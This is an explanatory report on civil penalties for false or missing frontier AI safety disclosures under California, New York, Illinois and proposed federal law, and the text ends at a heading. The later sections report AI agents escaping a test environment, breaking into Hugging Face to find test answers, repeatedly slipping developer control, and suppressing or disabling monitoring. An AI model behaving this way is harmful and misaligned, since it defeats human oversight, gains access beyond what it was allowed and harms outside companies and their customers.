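# Setting Civil Penalties for False or Missing Frontier AI Safety Disclosures

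## What developers must disclose and how a civil penalty works

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Three American states require the companies that build them to publish how they manage the most serious risks and to report serious safety incidents to the government. California enacted the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York finalized its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted the third law in the summer of 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but companies don't have to publish a safety framework or undergo audits until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois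 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that breaks one of these laws may owe a civil penalty, which is a payment to the government that doesn't require a criminal conviction.

The three laws define the same two categories of company. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but each state's main penalty clause applies only to large ones, so a state would need another statute to fine a smaller company for the same lapse.

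Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring software and bad medical advice fall outside the definition, however harmful they are.

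None of the three laws sets a level of risk that a model may not exceed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains this choice as a response to two risks, that regulating early may entrench bad policy and that waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The penalty is especially important under this approach because, if a state leaves the substance of safety to the company and asks mainly for a truthful account of it, a false account deprives the state of most of what it asked for.

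### The four duties

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

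California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these subjects. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) is stricter, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A thin framework is therefore probably easier to defend in California than in New York. All of these laws also give a developer a reason to promise little, because it can owe a penalty for breaking its own framework. A larger fine alone would strengthen that reason.

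The second duty is to publish a transparency report at or before the release of each new or substantially changed frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report covers basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Many companies already publish a "system card" or "model card" with a new model, and that card satisfies the duty if it contains the required information.

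Developers must also report critical safety incidents. The term covers four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

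The theft of a model's weights is not reportable under the first of these if it injures nobody. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, which can run from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A company in California could argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident because its internal review was still running. That argument would fail in New York and Illinois if the company already had enough facts to form a reasonable belief. All three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

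The last shared duty is a ban on materially false or misleading statements. Frontier developers may not make such statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make them about whether they are following their safety frameworks. On its face, the ban covers statements outside the required documents, such as those in a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement does not qualify.

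Other filings accompany these four, such as a summary, normally quarterly, of the risks from models that a large developer uses internally. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. Developers may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so a document with gaps is not necessarily incomplete. They must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

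### Ways to fail

A developer can break these duties in at least six ways, which differ greatly in how much harm they cause and how much the developer is to blame. The examples below are invented.

| Failure | Example | How the state laws treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing filed | A company launches a new frontier model with a price list and a video, and never publishes a transparency report. | Failure to publish a required document |
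| Filed late | The transparency report appears 19 days after the model does. | No separate category; on release day the document was missing |
| Filed incomplete | The report is on time but omits the results of the biological-weapons assessment, with no note of a redaction. | Failure to publish a "compliant" document |
| False by mistake | An employee pastes in test scores from an older model, so the report understates the new model's hacking ability. | False statement, unless made in good faith and reasonable |
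| Knowingly false | Managers have seen the model cross a danger threshold, and the report states that it stayed below. | False statement |
| Framework published but not followed | The framework promises an outside evaluation before every release; the company skips one to meet a launch date. | Failure to comply with its own framework |

Some cases can fall under two rows. Leaving out a bad test result makes a report incomplete and may also make the rest of it misleading. The skipped evaluation violates the framework even if the company never mentions it. If the transparency report lists the evaluation as done, the company has also made a false statement.

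In the case of the pasted test scores, the employee meant no harm, so the statement was made in good faith. For the good-faith exception to apply, a court would still have to find the statement reasonable, which depends on what the company did to catch such errors. Having a second person check the figures would help the company's case, while ignoring an engineer's warning would probably defeat it. Apart from this exception, the three penalty clauses do not vary fines by fault. A careless company and a lying one face the same cap, and their fines can differ only through the court's view of how severe each violation was.

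### From investigation to penalty

Only the state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue for these penalties. New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) rules out private suits under the act, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. A customer or rival who notices a false safety claim can report it to the state but cannot collect the penalty.

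Anyone can see that a transparency report is missing, but a false one is hard to tell from a true one from outside the company. The state may learn that a report is false from an incident report, an Illinois audit or an employee. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against staff responsible for managing these risks who reasonably believe that it has broken the act and tell the attorney general. The usual next steps are an investigation, a subpoena (a legal demand for documents or testimony) and a lawsuit. California took these steps against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2026, though over much broader conduct than a faulty filing. In August the state announced a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on September 29 it served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney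 General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The attorney general sued about six weeks later. The core allegation, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

In a disclosure case, the attorney general would have to prove that the company was a large frontier developer, was subject to the duty, and violated it. For a false statement, the state must also show that the statement was false or misleading, that it concerned one of the covered subjects, and that the error was material. Neither California nor Illinois includes "material" in its definitions, but in ordinary legal use it means important enough to affect the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the statement. Misreporting the result of a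 weapons test would almost certainly be material, though an incorrect release date is very unlikely to be.

SB 53 sets no special standard of proof for penalties, so the ordinary civil standard should apply, under which the state must show that its version is more likely true than not. California's legislators wrote in a stricter standard where they wanted one, as with the requirement that a developer defending against a retaliation claim produce "clear and convincing" evidence at one stage. The state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The act does not say who must prove good faith under the exception, but a court would probably expect the developer to do so, since the party relying on an exception usually carries the burden.

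If the state wins, the court sets the amount. In all three states the attorney general can only ask a court for the penalty, though summaries of these laws, including Wiley Rein's, sometimes describe the attorney general as imposing it. The court's only guide is the severity of the violation, with no list of factors to weigh. New York also has a separate, much smaller penalty that doesn't require a court. A large frontier developer must file a statement of its identity and ownership with a state office, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) allows that office, after notice and a hearing, to charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or false information in it stays uncorrected.

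The court sets the penalty for each violation, up to a cap. The cap is $1 million in California, and in New York and Illinois it rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The fine can be much lower than the cap, though news reports tend to quote the cap as though it were the fine. Under a $1 million cap, a court could properly order $20,000 for a report three days late and $900,000 for a deliberate lie about a weapons test. The total in one case can also exceed the cap if the company committed several violations. Many enforcement cases settle before a court sets a penalty, but the cap still matters because a company has little reason to pay much more in a settlement than it could lose at trial. If the cap is so low that the worst ordinary case reaches it, the court cannot punish a graver one more harshly.

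### What a fine is for

Damages compensate a person for a loss, and the size of the loss determines the amount. A false safety disclosure often leaves nobody with a measurable loss, since the model may never hurt anyone, and damages would then be zero. A civil penalty goes to the government and does not depend on injury. Under the version of the Illinois bill that the Senate passed, the money would go to a fund connected with the attorney general's office. SB 53 leaves duties and remedies under existing law in place alongside its civil penalty, so a person injured by a model could still sue under ordinary liability rules. A criminal fine differs from a civil penalty because the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind, and the company receives a conviction.

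Governments use civil penalties to deter violations, take away what the violator gained, and mark the conduct as wrong. These aims can require very different sums. Suppose a hypothetical developer, the example firm, has $50 billion in annual revenue, spends $40 billion a year on AI, and would gain $200 million in profit by releasing a model four weeks sooner. Its safety framework promises an outside evaluation that would take those four weeks, but the firm skips it, releases the model, and reports that the evaluation took place. Taking away the gain would require a penalty of $200 million. Deterrence may require more, because the firm can reasonably hope not to be caught. There is no obvious sum for marking the conduct as wrong, although a penalty too small for the firm to notice does so poorly. California's cap of $1 million for one violation equals half of one percent of the gain, or about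 ten and a half minutes of the firm's revenue.

The same cap looks ample for a firm that files three days late through an oversight and gains nothing by it. Whether a fine is too small therefore depends on which failure it is meant to penalize, and a single figure for all six failures will be wrong for some of them.

### Why the amount matters in Congress

The penalty Congress sets could become the only one, because a federal statute that preempts (displaces) the states' disclosure duties would also displace the state penalties. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption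 of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later bills have left the states more room, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the November midterm elections could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. If a federal standard displaced the state laws and carried a weak penalty or none, a false disclosure would cost developers less across the country, even if the disclosure duties were identical. The state laws already include a gentler way to avoid duplication. Each provides for the state to designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, which a developer may then follow instead. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, that failure counts as a violation of state law.

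## What the three state laws allow and how California has used its powers

California's penalty clause consists of one long sentence and a short one about who may sue. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces both. A large frontier developer becomes liable if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that SB 53 requires;
- makes one of the materially false or misleading statements that the act forbids;
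- fails to report a critical safety incident "as required";
- fails to comply with its own safety framework.

California's penalty is "dependent upon the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The clause took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois followed its wording closely, so all three laws leave most of the same questions open.

### Reading California's clause

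The word "compliant" extends the clause to incomplete documents, and "transmit" extends it to documents the public never sees, such as the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. But the act's only test of compliance is its lists of required contents, so a framework with one bland sentence on each of the ten required subjects might pass. To challenge it, the state would have to argue that so little text does not "describe" the company's approach at all.

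In the penalty clause, "as required" includes the deadlines for reporting incidents, so a complete and accurate report that arrives on day 16 is still a violation.

The duty to follow the framework is potentially the broadest of the four. A false statement violates the act only if it is materially false, but the clause does not limit framework breaches to material ones. If the example firm promises in its framework to send test results to its safety committee within ten working days, and they arrive on the eleventh, the firm is liable under a literal reading of the clause. Its only protection is that the attorney general may decide not to sue, or the court may find the lapse trivial and order a token sum.

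Much therefore depends on "severity," which the act does not define. If the example firm skipped an outside evaluation but reported that it took place, it would argue that severity means harm and that the model hurt nobody. The state would reply that severity means the risk the firm took and concealed. A court could also consider how long the false report stood, or whether managers knew about it. The company's wealth and profit have no obvious place in the calculation, because the clause refers to the severity of the violation. The penalty section of California's Unfair Competition Law gives courts fuller instructions, listing factors that include willfulness, persistence and the defendant's net worth. A court could borrow that list for SB 53, but the SB 53 clause does not direct it to.

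The act does not define "violation" either. The example firm's skipped evaluation and its false report look like two violations, with a combined maximum penalty of $2 million. If an executive then repeated the false claim in a blog post, a court could find a third violation or treat the post as part of the second.

Only the attorney general may sue, which excludes the district attorneys and city attorneys who can bring cases under the Unfair Competition Law. The clause also provides only for money, so the state has to look to other laws for a court order making a company publish a missing report, correct a false one or give up its profits.

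### What New York and Illinois changed

New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) lists the same four failures and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one, but it doesn't define "subsequent." Suppose a developer publishes false transparency reports in February, May and September 2027, and the attorney general learns of all three in 2028. If "subsequent" means later in time, the caps total $7 million. If it means after a court has found a first violation, none of the three reports is subsequent and the caps total $3 million. The wording slightly supports the larger figure, since it refers to "a first violation" in the singular and mentions no earlier judgment. The company could respond that a higher penalty for repetition makes sense only after a warning. A court would also have to decide whether a false statement made after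 a late incident report is "subsequent," or whether both violations must breach the same duty.

New York's section also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. Liability for the penalty doesn't depend on harm, so this argument would probably affect only severity. For example, a developer that failed to report an incident could argue that a hacker caused the injuries and ask for a smaller fine.

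New rules may reduce some of the uncertainty in New York before a case reaches court. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules under the act and can add reporting and publication requirements. The office could, for example, specify how much detail a transparency report needs.

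Illinois's SB 315 sets the same penalty amounts as New York's law and penalizes a fifth failure, not having the required annual audit. Its framework and audit duties begin a year after the rest of the act, so the attorney general will have less to enforce in 2027.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Missing or noncompliant document; false statement; unreported incident; breach of own framework | Same | Same, plus missing audit |
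| Cap | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each subsequent one | Same as New York |
| Who may sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Undefined | "Violation," "severity" | "Violation," "severity," "subsequent" | Same as New York |

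A developer usually publishes one transparency report for the whole country, so a single false report can violate all three laws. From 2027, the three caps will total $3 million for a first false report and could total $7 million for a repeat. Neither California's clause nor New York's reduces the penalty to reflect what another state has already collected.

New York has a separate daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes. If it fails to file, the office can charge $1,000 a day and, as Morrison Foerster adds, an amount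 equal to the assessments the developer owes. A full year's delay would cost $365,000 in daily penalties. The example firm takes in $1,000 of revenue in less than a second, so the rate is unlikely to deter it. But this penalty avoids several of the main clause's drafting problems, because it sets a fixed amount per day and the total grows until the developer files.

The two New York penalties may also overlap. A disclosure statement is a document the act requires, so a developer that never files one has arguably failed to "transmit a compliant document" and could also owe up to $1 million under section 1427. The developer would argue that the legislature meant the specific penalty for this lapse to be the only one. A drafter who combines a daily penalty with a general one should state whether a company can owe both.

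### How $10 million became $1 million

California's and New York's caps both began at $10 million. California lawmakers cut theirs to $1 million in the last weeks before the legislature passed SB 53. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists the cut among 13 changes intended "to address opposition concerns." The list gives no reason for choosing $1 million. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied its largest fines to the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and earlier drafts of SB 53 set different penalties depending on what the company knew. The enacted version of SB 53 includes neither approach.

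The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other technology associations said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that it would show that safety does not stifle success.

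OpenAI, which lobbied against the bill, warned in a 2025 letter to Newsom about the burden of compliance on smaller firms. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the letter: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." This is a reasonable objection to broad reporting duties but a weak one to a large fine in SB 53, because the fine applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The same round of amendments raised that threshold from $100 million.

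A better argument against larger fines is that the penalty clause leaves its key terms undefined. A $10 million cap would multiply the cost of losing a dispute over what those terms mean and give companies more reason to remove specific promises from their frameworks. Separate state penalties for the same document make this worse, and a developer can't reduce its risk much by being careful if it doesn't know how a court will count violations.

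One of the other amendments answers part of this objection by adding the good-faith exception for false statements, which left the legislature less reason to keep the maximum penalty for lying low. The exception does not cover breaches of a framework, so the objection is stronger there. The legislature could have addressed it by requiring that a breach be material, without lowering the penalty for lying.

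Even a fine at the original $10 million cap would have taken only 5 percent of the example firm's gain from an early release. For companies that large, the other amendments may have mattered at least as much as the cut in the cap. One of them limited certain reportable incidents to those that cause harm, and it became important within a year.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she reportedly wanted a flat $1 million penalty. If that report is right, the $3 million cap for later violations is a compromise between the governor and the legislature. The alert's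 excerpt from Hochul's signing memo covers frameworks, 72-hour reporting and the new office, but not fines.

New York's statutes therefore briefly contained the larger amounts. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026) preserves the earlier text, with its $10 million maximum. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill, repealed and replaced that article. Morrison Foerster presents the change mainly as alignment with California, which makes compliance in several states easier. Federal pressure may also have contributed. Eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard," and a law that closely resembled California's stood out less as a target.

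New York's statute sets no minimum fine, and the most a court can order for a first violation is $1 million, although DWT also describes the fines as "starting at" that amount.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53 about six weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026) reported it in February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for rating dangerous abilities. The Midas Project said that this rating required extra safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behavior, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

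OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, although OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

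As this dispute shows, SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable but gives no rule for interpreting unclear ones. Under ordinary contract law, a court may read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, which would favor the state. OpenAI could respond that nobody should pay a penalty for breaking an unclear rule. If the explanation in the safety report only clarified the framework, the company may have complied, but if it materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified version with a justification. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

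The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, alleging at least three violations. In May OpenAI had published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with "emerging legal requirements," including SB 53. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promises in the document to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the published safety reports gave no tiers for any of them.

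OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as explaining how that approach fits specific legal requirements. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so those tests could not have fulfilled that part of the promise.

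The September allegation looks easier to prove than the one in February, because anyone can check whether a safety report contains a tier, while judging whether a model has long-range autonomy takes expertise. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it appears to have broken its framework. If it assigned them but left them out of its transparency reports, those reports may not comply, since a large developer has to summarize the results of its assessments under its framework. OpenAI's best defense is probably that its existing tests were the promised assessments under another name, though that is harder to argue for loss of control.

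Even if the state clearly won, the maximum penalty would be uncertain. Three releases, each missing four tiers, could count as one continuing violation, three violations or 12, which would cap the penalty at $1 million, $3 million or $12 million, respectively.

OpenAI's two documents also bear on the argument that fines discourage specific promises. The Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, while the newer document covers legal obligations. A company could split its commitments this way to keep the more ambitious ones outside the penalty clause. OpenAI's split has not clearly had that effect, because the newer document includes a loss-of-control assessment that the Preparedness Framework lacks.

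### The Hugging Face attack and the state's lawsuit

The case California did bring is against OpenAI, whose experimental models escaped a closed testing environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had reached five customer datasets.

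OpenAI disclosed the attack even though SB 53 did not require it to, according to a Politico report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack had injured nobody. This limit was one of the concessions in the 2025 negotiations, when the legislature narrowed certain categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm." A fine of any size would have been useless here because OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

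A model deceiving its developer can be a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. The state might have argued that a hacking test is not designed to do that. A later episode may fit the category better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one about either episode.

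The attack led to Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation and the subpoena. Xinhua dates the announcement of the investigation to September rather than August, and the subpoena to September 30 rather than September 29. In an interview that week, Bonta said the state was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

On November 16 the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. It does not cite SB 53, and the accounts by Xinhua, Boone and Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,'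 Lack of Oversight*, describe no claim under that law. The suit therefore appears not to seek SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. The state can prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law by showing that a company broke some other statute, and the caption would not show which one. Some of the allegations resemble SB 53 violations. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and secure testing environments and failed to follow its internal policies. The same facts might support a separate penalty if those policies include the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

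The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. SB 53 does not require developers to publish every loss of control, so the difference is not in itself a violation. It would support a claim of deception if OpenAI had led the public to believe there were only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says the company answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

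The state is asking for several remedies:

- court orders to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance;
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant;
- restitution, meaning the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly;
- surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

Barmann reports that the state also wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title mentions only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. The $2,500 penalty is one four-hundredth of SB 53's $1 million maximum. If a court counted eighty incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting the people misled could produce a far larger total. The court orders and the surrender of profits are probably worth more to the state than the penalties, and SB 53's penalty clause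 provides for neither. That difference and the narrow definition of a reportable incident would be enough to explain why Bonta relied on older, more general laws.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the statement to Boone, he cited the company's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, which gives some support to his point about other labs. But those disclosures don't answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards, which depends on what OpenAI told the public.

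By early December 2026, 11 months after SB 53 took effect, there was no public report of a court imposing a penalty under it. An investigation or settlement negotiation could be under way without the public knowing, but nobody can yet say from experience how a court would measure severity or count violations.

OpenAI has asked California to expand the law it once opposed. In August it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to afford them. As Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, the proposal would add duties without changing the $1 million cap.

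## What the federal bills would allow

The FRONTIER Act keeps California's cap of $1 million per violation but counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it, and Trahan has since announced a revised version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has four civil penalty clauses.

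| Clause | Conduct | Amount | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(j) | Any violation of section 4, which covers frameworks, yearly audits, transparency reports and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation, each day counting separately | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in |
| 4(k)(6) | Operating without a current registration, giving false information in it, or not paying the fee on time | $10,000 a day | Same |
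| 5(p)(2) | Breaking the rules on independent assessment, or misrepresenting something material in the follow-up report | Up to $1 million per violation, each day counting separately | Same |
| 8(m) | Violating an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation, each day counting separately | U.S. attorney general |

The bill classifies companies by size differently than the states do. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A startup that had $400 million in revenue last year and spent $2 billion on AI would not be covered by the states' main penalty clauses but would count as large under the bill. The example firm would be very large.

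### What the penalty clauses cover

Section 4(j) applies to any frontier developer "that violates this section." A small company that launches a frontier model without a transparency report would therefore face the same maximum penalty as the example firm. The section also covers any failure to follow the safety framework, however minor. An outside auditor must report each year whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, but the penalty clause isn't limited to substantial violations. A developer could pass its audit and still face a penalty for sending test results to a committee a day late.

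The bill fixes two weaknesses in California's law. It directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a framework with only one bland sentence on each subject would be less likely to pass. It also requires developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this rule.

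The registration penalty in section 4(k) is ten times New York's daily rate. A full year without a registration would bring a penalty of $3.65 million, equal to about 38 minutes of the example firm's revenue. Because the daily sum is fixed, a court would have little room to reduce it for a harmless oversight. As in New York's law, the penalties overlap. Registration is one of the duties in section 4, so a company that never registers could also owe up to $1 million a day under section 4(j).

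Section 5 requires very large developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization, a private body that judges whether their safeguards are adequate. The penalty clause appears to contain an error in its list of the subsections it enforces. The list includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general opt in and places no duty on developers, but omits subsection (l), which requires developers to keep unredacted assessment reports and supporting material for five years. A developer that destroyed those records would therefore owe no penalty under the clause as written. The bill also forbids verification organizations from knowingly misrepresenting anything material, but it sets no fine for them, and their main risk is losing their license.

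The $10 million penalty is for defying an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A willful violation would also be a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison. The criminal fine would be at most $1 million per violation, only a tenth of the civil maximum.

### Who may sue and how a court sets the amount

The bill would let the U.S. attorney general seek an injunction as well as a penalty. Unlike SB 53's penalty clause, it would therefore give the government a direct way to make a company publish a missing report.

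A state attorney general could sue for the federal penalty after opting in to receive developers' reports. The bill says that states opt in "pursuant to" federal regulations, but it permits rather than requires the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write them. If that official never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in. A drafter who wants state enforcement should require the Under Secretary to write the regulations, or let a state opt in by sending a letter.

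The bill also gives federal cases priority. A state must normally notify the federal government before it sues. A pending federal suit would bar new state suits over the same violations and suspend existing ones. Section 4 refers to a federal suit "under subparagraph (A)," but that provision authorizes only state suits, so the cross-reference needs correcting. Because the bill does not coordinate state suits, California and New York could both sue over the same false report. The bill also does not specify whether a state would keep the money it collected.

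Section 4(j) sets only a maximum penalty and gives judges no guidance on choosing an amount, while the three state laws at least make the penalty depend on severity. A court would probably borrow factors from other federal penalty statutes, such as the seriousness of the violation, the company's good faith and what it gained, but the parties could dispute which ones to use. The Commerce Department could not easily settle this by regulation, because the bill's list of permitted rules does not include penalty factors, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the department's rulemaking power as narrow. The Justice Department could publish a policy on the penalties it will seek, but courts would not have to follow it.

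The $1 million federal cap would probably rise over time without further action by Congress, an advantage over the state caps. A general federal statute requires agencies to adjust their maximum civil penalties for inflation each year.

### False statements outside the transparency report

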